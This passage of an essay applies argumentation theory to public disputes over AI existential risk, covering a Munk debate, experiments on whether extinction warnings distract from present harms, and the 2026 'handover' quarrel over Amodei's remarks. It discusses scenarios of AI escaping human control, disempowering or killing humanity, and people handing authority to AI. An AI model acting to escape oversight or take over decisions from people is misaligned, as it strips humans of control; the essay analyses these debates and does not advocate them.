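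### The disagreement space of the resolution

The main points on which an opponent could challenge someone who defended the resolution in that hall were these:

- AI research will at some point produce systems that could overpower or displace humanity (empirical).
- Such systems might pursue harmful aims of their own, or carry out those of malicious people (empirical).
- Developers and governments can't be relied on to prevent this (empirical).
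- It could happen within a few decades (empirical).
- "Existential" covers a permanent loss of control as well as extinction (definitional).
- "Threat" covers a danger that people will probably avert (definitional).
- The probability is high enough to be worth worrying about (evaluative).
- The danger deserves attention even at the expense of present harms (evaluative).
- People should warn the public about it in these terms (prescriptive).
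- Governments should pause or restrict AI research (prescriptive).

A person could vote for the resolution while rejecting the claim about the next few decades, as Byrnes's meteor shows, or the claim about a pause. The definitional points are harder to avoid. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, told Tegmark that an existential risk generally means either the end of civilisation or a setback from which it can't recover. One of the three routes to disaster that Tegmark described to The Hub was competition, in which companies, armies and governments that leave decisions to AI defeat those that don't, until people are neither in control nor needed. Tegmark thought extinction could well follow. But if it didn't, and the machines' economy flourished, it isn't clear whether the outcome would meet Griffiths's definition.

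Griffiths used two versions of the resolution. He referred to an existential "risk" when he put it to LeCun, but to an existential "threat" when he introduced Tegmark to listeners. Many people would call a 1% chance of extinction a risk but hesitate to call it a threat.

A different resolution creates a different disagreement space. In February 2021, Mitchell debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell in an earlier Munk debate. According to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the resolution was that the pursuit of "true AI" is among "the great existential risks of our time". This wording includes a ranking, so a comparison with other existential risks would have been directly relevant. It also requires the debaters to agree on what true AI is.

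### What the vote could have measured

Six days after the 2023 debate, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That doesn't follow from a three-point swing. Suppose 67 people in an audience of 100 start at yes on the resolution and 33 at no. If three switch from yes to no and nobody else moves, the result is 64 to 36. The result is the same if 20 switch from yes to no and 17 switch from no to yes, but then 37% have changed their opinions. The true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 69%.

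Even that assumes the same people voted both times. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. If supporters of the resolution were a little less likely to reply, the swing could have appeared without anyone changing their mind.

A complete count would still have been hard to interpret, because people can vote the same way for different reasons or vote differently despite sharing a forecast. Suppose two members of the audience both put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. One thinks any appreciable chance of extinction is a threat and votes yes. The other uses the word only for things that will probably happen and votes no. A third person may start with a yes, hear Mitchell say that talk of such a threat draws attention away from present harms, and switch to no without changing their forecast.

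The scoring also gave the debaters a reason to widen the dispute. The team that gained votes won, so a doubt about any of the ten points was useful if it changed a voter's mind.

An audience can answer more precise questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a survey at a Harvard University event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The audience filled in the same questionnaire before and after the event. They estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. They also answered separate questions about how confident they were in their estimates and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority.

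The word "unimpeded" excludes efforts to prevent the catastrophe, the first item on Byrnes's list, and "severe disempowerment" makes it clear that losing control counts. The researchers matched the two sets of answers from 89 people, so they could see whose answers had changed. After the event, the median probability was 70%, and 96% agreed about the priority. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion, because the audience at an author's talk about such a book is not a random sample and the author helped to run the survey. Still, a person who thought the risk was small but worth a great deal of effort could say so, which was impossible in Toronto. Organisers who prefer a debate could hold separate votes on the forecast and the policy.

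### When widening a dispute is legitimate

Someone might reply to Byrnes that debates ought to spread, because leaving a weak premise unstated doesn't make it stronger. LeCun's assurance that nobody will build AI that can't be made safe depends on the unstated premises that developers would recognise the danger in time and that they would be able to stop. Tegmark disputed the second when he told The Hub that commercial pressure had already overcome years of advice to keep powerful systems off the internet and not to teach them to write code. This moves the discussion from engineering to economics, but LeCun has little reason to object, since his forecast is partly about what companies will do.

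Jackson's later work supports the reply. Schneider, in *QOTD*, quotes a 2018 paper in which Jackson observes that people often feel that something is seriously wrong with what they have just heard, but can't yet say what. Jackson thinks an argument may bring hidden beliefs into the open, but they don't have to be in the open before it starts. Jacobs, Jackson and Zhang (2022) make a similar case from a presidential press conference in *What Was the President's Standpoint and When Did He Take It?* They treat standpoints as products of the exchange, whereas other theorists treat them as limits on what the exchange can be about. If Jacobs, Jackson and Zhang are right, the confrontation stage can only fix an issue provisionally, and the parties will have to return to it as they discover what they disagree about.

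That is a good argument for letting a debate spread, but it doesn't make every challenge relevant to the resolution. One can test relevance by asking what the speaker would have to give up if the challenge succeeded. If companies would not stop, LeCun would lose much of his case. If a pause turned out to be a bad idea, Tegmark would have to withdraw his call for one, but AI might be just as dangerous. LeCun and Mitchell were entitled to question Tegmark about the pause because he had publicly asked for it, but the answer was no reason to vote either way. Attributing the same policy to everyone who voted yes, including Byrnes, would have been a straw man.

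Mitchell's point about distraction is the most difficult case. It is an objection to issuing the warning, and Schumann and Oswald count the appropriateness of a speech act among the things people can properly dispute. A passenger may be right that the engine sounds odd and still be wrong to shout about it. So Byrnes is right that the point is no evidence against the resolution, but it doesn't follow that Mitchell should have kept quiet about it. Byrnes later conceded that money and careers spent on one problem are not available for another.

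However, whether a warning is a harmful distraction depends partly on how likely the danger is, so to establish her point Mitchell first needed to win the argument about the forecast, or at least say what probability she was assuming. She could have separated the two questions by telling the audience that even if Bengio and Tegmark were right about the danger, they were wrong to talk about it this way. Listeners who agreed with her about that, and with Bengio about the danger, would then have known to vote yes.

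## Taking one standpoint for another

Standpoint confusion is the mistake of treating one standpoint as another. A listener in Toronto would have made this mistake if they took Mitchell's objection to the warning as a denial of the danger.

Argumentation theorists describe this mistake, but "standpoint confusion" is not their standard term for it. Pragma-dialecticians have a rule that people may attack only a standpoint the other party has put forward. Logicians have an older name, *ignoratio elenchi*, for refuting something other than what the opponent claimed. *Ignoring a standpoint as a type of strategic manoeuvering* (2008) names a related move, in which someone passes over what the other person said.

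Confusing two standpoints differs from lying because it can be honest, and the listener can do it as easily as the speaker. It also differs from changing one's mind. Suppose a researcher calls AI a grave danger in March and opposes a ban in June. An interviewer who accuses the researcher of inconsistency has confused a forecast with a prescription, since the researcher has withdrawn nothing. For real contradictions, *The Reasonableness Of Retracting A Standpoint In A Political Interview* (2010) treats withdrawing a standpoint as a legitimate way to end the discussion, as long as the accuser leaves the other person free to defend it instead. The confusion also differs from a straw man, which people attack, because an admirer can confuse two standpoints while praising the speaker for a view the speaker doesn't hold.

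### Four forms of the mistake

People often take a forecast for an endorsement. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, follows AI companies as they automate their own research. In one ending AI kills almost everyone, and in the other developers slow down and humanity survives, with a small committee in control of superintelligence. A reader could easily take the happier ending for a plan. Kokotajlo and his colleagues evidently expected this, because they wrote that the scenario was not a recommendation and that they didn't endorse many of the choices in that ending. The November 2026 quarrel over AI and human "free will" was partly about the same distinction, between expecting people to hand decisions to machines and wanting them to.

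People can also mistake a forecast that AI will be powerful for alarm about it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, write that ties between Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen expects AI to be powerful, but in a 2023 essay he dismissed the idea that it would decide to kill humanity as a category error, and he wanted companies to build it as fast as they could.

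People can mistake the claim that AI poses a serious risk for a call to ban it. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The original Luddites smashed machines, but Musk and Hawking had signed a letter asking for research into making AI robust and beneficial, and Musk had just helped found a company to build AI. Stuart Russell later compared the award to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out that a reactor needs controls.

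People can easily misread a probability quoted without its conditions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with ours) at about one in ten over the next century. Ord explained that this estimate allowed for humanity noticing the danger and working to reduce it, and that it would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. Anyone who reads one in ten as the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts will underestimate how worried Ord is.

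The mistake can also distort policy. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% without safety work and 10% with it. Someone who says 30% and someone who says 10% may agree completely, if the first is estimating the risk without the work and the second the risk with it. A government that cancelled the work because the risk was "only 10%" would raise it to 30%. In the threshold formula, p has to be the probability without the precaution under discussion, though it can allow for precautions that other people will take anyway.

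In the last form, a reader takes "this is a risk" to mean "this matters more than present harms". In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion, which contrasts "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with discussion of "actual risks". But the Center had ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and had not compared it with biased software. Calling only some risks "actual" also takes a side on the forecast, because if AI might kill everyone, that is an actual risk too.

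The editors may have meant something else, that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects whatever the speakers intend. Researchers can test that.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the distraction argument, which has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. The second is that if it does, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI does today. The paper questions both. ChatGPT may have prompted the investment, and the investment may then have caused the fear. More investment also doesn't have to mean less attention to present harms. But the paper grants that executives could distract people by resisting regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves. An essay in Undark suggests they might want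 to because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires less of them than dealing with immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics.

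The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. This table gives the changes relative to the control group. The P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for running many tests.

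| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
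| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from the one the distraction argument implies, although only one of those six is statistically convincing. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, with a p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi say in their results that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a better summary than their title.

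The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. They also had trouble separating different claims in their own questions. In the first experiment, they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. They later suspected that the answers mixed likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about each.

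In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and about equal in impact. But participants could rate both highly, so the ratings don't measure how people divide limited attention between them. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage.

The critics are often worried about institutions anyway. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments count against a simple story about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Bareis and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023, and that the Center for AI Safety helped draft a Californian safety bill. This is good evidence that the warnings reached politicians.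 To show that the warnings distracted them, we would also need to know what they would have done about, say, police use of AI if nobody had mentioned extinction.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is probably good advice for debates, but it is harder for a ministry to follow, because money it spends on one risk is not available for another.

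### "AI is normal technology"

Sometimes a speaker deliberately puts several standpoints into one sentence. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that they use the sentence "AI is normal technology" to describe existing AI, predict how AI will develop in the foreseeable future, and prescribe how people should treat it. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and contrast their view with one that treats AI as something like a separate species.

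The description is roughly that today's AI is a tool that people can control and that takes time to change how they work. An article in Prospect supports this with an example from radiology. Around 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, declared that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously outpace them. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. Hinton had based his recommendation on a forecast that he has since withdrawn. Cases where AI spread faster or escaped its users' control would weaken the description, but they wouldn't show what governments should do.

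Part of the prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If an AI easily beats the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about forecasting, but their description of AI in 2025 could still be accurate. Their main prescription, resilience, could also still be sound. It means preparing institutions to cope with harms that nobody foresaw, which might be even more useful if AI turned out stronger than they expected.

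The policy prescription can also be wrong even if the rest of the position is right. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so policy should concentrate on deployment. Someone could agree that AI will take decades to change the economy and still want governments to inspect models before release, because one leaked model might help someone make a pathogen. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues claim by claim in this way, quoting passages from their essay with the disputed parts in bold, so Narayanan and Kapoor can see what they have to defend.

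Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up misreadings of their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that few people foresaw the effects of AI companions. They would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but they wanted a title that opposed the idea that AI is exceptional. They were also puzzled by readers who adopted their view because they found GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities grow quickly, so a single model, whether weak or a breakthrough, isn't evidence either way.

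The guide is less clear about whether a reader can accept only part of its worldview. It says that its arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. But it also warns that mixing its worldview with that of *AI 2027* risks producing an inconsistent "hodgepodge", and that if its worldview is wrong, it is probably wrong wholesale. These remarks are compatible, because two claims can be logically independent even when evidence against one is a reason to doubt the other. An AI that beat every human forecaster wouldn't contradict the claim that hospitals change slowly, but it would cast doubt on the judgement of people who had said that human teams could keep up.

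They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they think human choices could still lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. That is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test. If AI transformed the economy within three years, they could say either that they had been wrong or that governments had ignored their advice. They would be easier to hold to account if they said in advance which outcomes would prove them wrong. They have begun something like this with a project to detect when AI agents cross certain ability thresholds, which they say would put their theses under more stress.

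People who accept an argument can still object to its label. The writer in Prospect was sympathetic to the essay's argument but worried about the word "normal". A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell expected the label to lead to "constructive misinterpretation", since readers would demand to know how anyone could call generative AI normal.

### Thick terms and verbal disputes

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. Suppose one person says that a chatbot "understands" English because it answers questions correctly, and another says that it doesn't because it has no experiences. If both accept that it answers correctly and has no experiences, they disagree only about what "understands" means. They can test whether their dispute is verbal by trying to state it without using that word.

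Some arguments about words are worth having. In a 2013 paper, the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell describe "metalinguistic negotiation", in which speakers use a word to press for a particular way of using it. One of their examples is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides may know everything about the horse and still disagree about whether the word should cover horses. They care because a place among the greatest athletes of the century is an honour. Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can negotiate the use of a word without realising it, which is their reply to the obvious objection that the speakers think they are talking about athletes, not about English.

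Such arguments are especially common over thick terms, words that both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams, who popularized the label in the 1980s, gave "courage" and "brutality" as examples. Calling a police officer brutal both describes what the officer did and condemns it. Someone who approves of what the officer did will use another word, such as "firm". Defining "brutal" can't be neutral, because whoever defines it is also deciding whom to condemn.

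### "Existential catastrophe"

"Existential catastrophe" is also a thick term, though it sounds more technical than "brutal". In 2013, Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Anyone applying either definition has to decide which futures are worth having.

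Other people prefer a measurable definition, such as a lasting collapse in the world's population, which is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute used. The two kinds of definition classify some futures differently:

| Future | Loss of potential? | Population collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and then does nothing of value | Yes | Yes |
| Billions live comfortably, but machines make every important decision for ever | Probably, if self-government is part of humanity's potential | No |
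| Flourishing AI successors replace people | Perhaps not, if the successors are of the right kind | Yes |
| A permanent ban keeps humanity at today's level of technology | Yes for Bostrom, who counts permanent stagnation | No |

Someone who welcomes AI successors could therefore expect humanity to die out and still give a low probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Their estimate would look like a sceptic's, even though the sceptic expects people to survive. A forecaster who uses the population definition would not count a future in which people live comfortably but have lost control, which is an outcome many people fear.

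Chalmers's test shows that part of this is verbal. Two forecasters who seem to disagree about existential catastrophe may give the same probability for the future in each row of the table but still argue about which futures should be called existential catastrophes, because governments are more likely to spend money to prevent an "existential catastrophe" than a "disappointing equilibrium". That would be a metalinguistic negotiation about priorities. Forecasters can avoid it by giving a probability for each future before deciding what to call it.

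### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before the AI company Anthropic first offered shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

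Most of the reasons in the statement are empirical. According to the statement, Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI capable of improving itself, despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such AI and that it could put great power in few hands. The statement also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Readers can check claims like these against documents. "Reckless" and "self-serving" are evaluative, and the demand that "we must reject" the company's attempt to amass power is prescriptive.

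The contrast between warning and racing needs another premise. A person could consistently think that self-improving AI is very dangerous and that it would be better for a careful company to build it before a careless one does. Anthropic has long defended its work in roughly this way. The signatories could answer that a careful company at the front makes everyone else hurry, or that no company is careful enough. Those are causal claims, and proving that Anthropic has issued warnings doesn't establish either.

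The signatories had very different reasons to sign. They include Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that they "disagree on almost everything". Such a group can easily agree that a company is "not safe" without agreeing on why. Calling a company safe means thinking that it meets every standard that matters, so each signatory can deny that it is safe by choosing a different standard that it fails.

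The word "safe" doesn't specify which harms count. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harms from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Someone who worries mainly about extinction could make the opposite complaint and also conclude that the company isn't safe.

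Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, after a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company says it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its policy on when to slow down. The company was replying to the researcher rather than to the statement, and the signatories could accept much of what it said, because even the strongest safeguards in the industry may still be inadequate.

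Anthropic and its critics would still disagree without the word "safe" about whether anyone should build self-improving AI and whether Anthropic's participation makes matters better or worse, so their dispute isn't merely verbal. But the word was also worth disputing, particularly that week, because many potential investors would never read a safety policy but would still prefer a company that others called safe.

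## Straw men and fair attribution

On 25 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" to AI. The news outlet Axios had reported that morning on a quarrel about the subject among the heads of AI companies. Whether Axios treated Amodei fairly depends on what he had said before and on how freely one may restate another person's view.

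### The standpoint rule

Pragma-dialecticians have ten rules for a critical discussion. The third, the standpoint rule, requires anyone attacking a standpoint to address the one the other party actually advanced. People break it by inventing a standpoint for their opponent or by distorting the real one, for instance by dropping its qualifications.

In a chapter of *Logic and Argumentation* (van Benthem, van Eemeren and colleagues, 1996), the Canadian logician Douglas Walton explained the straw man in terms of commitments. He adopted three conditions from an earlier textbook: a critic attributes a position to someone, that person really holds a different one, and the critic attacks the first as if it were theirs. Walton takes a person's position to be everything they have committed themselves to in the conversation, so a straw man is an attack on something they haven't committed themselves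 to.

In Walton's example, Bob defends moderate laws against industrial pollution. Arlene replies that people like him want to return the planet to its pristine state, and are therefore committed to abolishing private property and manufacturing. If Bob said nothing of the kind, she has argued against a position he didn't take. Walton counts a misreport as a straw man only when it is used to attack the person misreported. People who claim that Einstein proved morality to be relative misreport him, but they do so to borrow his authority, so Walton doesn't count this as a straw man.

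A straw man can also harm the person who uses it. Walton quotes a textbook's warning that an ideology with a large and lasting following must have some merit, so anyone who knows only a ridiculous version of it will underestimate their opponents. And if Bob gives up, both of them may believe they have settled a question they never discussed.

### Distorted, weak and hollow men

In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished misrepresenting an opponent from choosing a weak one. In *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men* (2011), Aikin and John Casey added a third form, inventing an opponent.

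The most familiar kind of straw man distorts an opponent's view. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* warns about AI but also criticises people who are more worried than he is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, welcomed many of the warnings but thought that Amodei's account of these people was sometimes "a clear strawman". The podcaster Liron Shapira complained more specifically of an "inevitability" straw man. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone hasn't said that it must, so showing that catastrophe is avoidable doesn't answer them. Worried people can also create straw men, for example by restating Yann LeCun's view that engineers will make AI safe as the view that AI can't be dangerous.

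A weak man is a real person, accurately quoted, whom a critic picks because they are easy to refute. The critic then wrongly treats the refutation as an answer to everyone on that side. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans "a bootloader" for the machines that will replace them. A critic of AI companies could quote Davis word for word and still mislead readers about what most developers want. Teslo avoids this by adding that the view doesn't seem common and by spending most of the article on people who want humanity to survive.

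People who worry about extinction have been misrepresented too. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that some critics trace all such worry to eugenics, through a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Some worried people do hold one or more of these views, but refuting transhumanism doesn't address the argument of someone who fears extinction because they have children.

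Walton also quotes a subtler version of the straw man, which the logician Augustus De Morgan described in 1847. A critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another from other members, then attributes the conclusion to the whole party, though every member may deny it. Suppose some researchers expect superintelligence within five years, and others think that making it safe would take twenty. A critic could combine these claims to report that AI researchers think we are doomed. But the first group may expect safety to be easy, and the second may expect superintelligence to be forty years away.

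A hollow man is a view that nobody holds. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei was angry about a claim attributed to figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. The claim was that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely, and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" and insisted that he had never said anything like it. If he is right, the view was invented, but he is a real person who could reply. Often the critic invents the opponent as well, with a phrase such as "some people say". A speaker at a safety rally could do this by claiming that Silicon Valley would accept extinction in exchange for better chatbots.

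### Checking an attribution

A critic who wants to be fair, or a reader who wants to know whether a critic has been, can check an attribution in four steps:

1. Find the speaker's exact words, with enough context to see what they were about.
2. List what the words commit the speaker to, including any premise the argument needs.
3. Compare the attributed claim with this list in kind (a forecast or a prescription, say), scope (which decisions, and whose) and strength (might, will or must).
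4. Ask whether the speaker would accept the attributed claim.

Walton treats a person's exact words, quoted in context, as the ultimate evidence of their position. When there is no record, he allows a critic to presume tentatively that the person shares the usual views of their side, but the person can rebut this. A critic who supplies an unstated premise will also be tempted to make it absolute. If a campaigner argues that a company will cut corners because companies under pressure do, the argument requires only that they usually do, so a single careful company doesn't refute it.

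The fourth step resembles the ideological Turing test, in which people try to state an opposing view well enough to pass for someone who holds it. This step alone can't settle whether an attribution is fair, because speakers sometimes deny embarrassing things they did say, so a denial is a reason to recheck their original words. A fair summary also may not bring people closer to agreement. Opponents in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could summarise each other's views well and still disagreed.

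### The "free will" dispute of November 2026

The Axios report that Amodei objected to was Madison Mills's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). It described a "common view inside Anthropic" that people should give superintelligent AI some of their power to make decisions. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills wrote that some employees thought humanity will, "and in many cases should", hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. Critics told Axios this was a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Mills also quoted several of Amodei's earlier remarks, shown here with the kind of claim in each.

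| When | Amodei's remark | Kind of claim | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AI systems will lead research and will be "ordering humans" around | Forecast | Laboratories |
| 2024, in an essay | AI might distribute resources by what it "thinks makes sense to reward" in people, perhaps on the basis of human values | Possibility | The economy |
| February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" | Prescription | Some decisions |
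| February 2026 | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | Conditional prescription | Defence |

Mills also reported that Amodei expects people to want "to stay in charge" of many decisions, including some that AI would make better than they would. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

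These remarks commit Amodei to letting AI make some decisions that lives depend on, but not to letting it make all of them, let alone to surrendering free will. The remark about laboratories is no evidence that he wants AI to order people about, because he can expect that without wanting it. The remark about the economy supports that reading even less, since he was describing one possible outcome.

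Amodei called the charge "absurd". *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes part of his reply, in which he said that his essays constantly return to the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he also compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that greater efficiency would not justify either. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its reporting and that Mills had covered Anthropic's response at length.

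The headline was about surrendering free will, which almost nobody would defend, but the article's first sentence was about surrendering "some decision-making power", which almost nobody could oppose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called this framing uncharitable, since he hands over some decision-making power whenever he has Claude write code for him. The claim worth arguing about, that employees want to hand over authority, is between these two in scope.

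Amodei mostly answered the headline, which was fair because many people read nothing else, but refuting the strongest version of a charge does not refute the weaker ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. He did offer a distinction that would explain most of them. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling the handover of governance "a terrible idea" and describing his view of automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, as "mixed". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

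The distinction between tasks and governance works well for cars and less well for weapons or the distribution of resources. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. A critic could therefore ask Amodei where a task ends and governance begins, since he doesn't explain this in his reply. But asking that is different from reporting that he has already chosen government by AI.

Amodei's denial can't show what his employees think. Nobody outside Axios can apply the first step to what they said, because Mills paraphrased anonymous sources. De Morgan's warning applies here. If some employees say that humanity will hand over authority and others say that it should, a reporter who combines the two claims could describe a group that hardly exists. Mills attributed both beliefs to the same employees and may well have had good grounds, but readers can't tell without quotations.

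Teslo gives one such quotation, from a man who builds AI at a large, unnamed company. He saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI once superintelligence exists, but it was "not my preferred outcome", though he preferred it to everyone dying. He has little enthusiasm for the outcome he forecasts, and anyone who called him a supporter of handover would need to add that he was comparing it with everyone dying.

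Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had already drawn this distinction. In October, he gave a lecture at Harvard, later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), about the industry's belief that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this belief because they find the outcome "inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. He told Axios much the same about AI safety circles: "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Ball deserves credit for not blurring the difference, since he works for Anthropic's main rival and had a motive to do so.

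The label that caught on, "handoverism," blurs the difference between predicting an outcome and endorsing it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, defines it as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. That definition covers both people who expect a handover but dread it and people who want one. Walton gives an older example of a label that works against the person labelled. When a church calls a view heretical, we learn only that the church opposes it.

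Still, handover isn't a hollow man. Teslo reads the writer Scott Alexander as preferring to let a godlike AI choose a direction for humanity, if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Critics of handover can argue with Alexander, but refuting him doesn't necessarily refute Amodei.

Amodei's rivals were less specific about whom they were opposing. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills noted that the critics had not named Anthropic. This protected them from a charge of misquoting anyone, but it left listeners to guess whose view they were attacking. Castro reports that at a conference in November, Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same phrase Amodei used, so a listener who thought Altman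 was attacking Amodei's position would have misunderstood that position.

Amodei did something similar in return, accusing unnamed executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Readers can check these accusations only against a particular executive and product, and he named neither.

The quotations show that Amodei would let AI make some important decisions, and the anonymous sources are a reason to think that some of his employees would go further. Neither supports the headline as a description of him. Mowshowitz compared the denial with Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, and he doubted that the company had fully approved it.

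### Drawing out unwelcome implications

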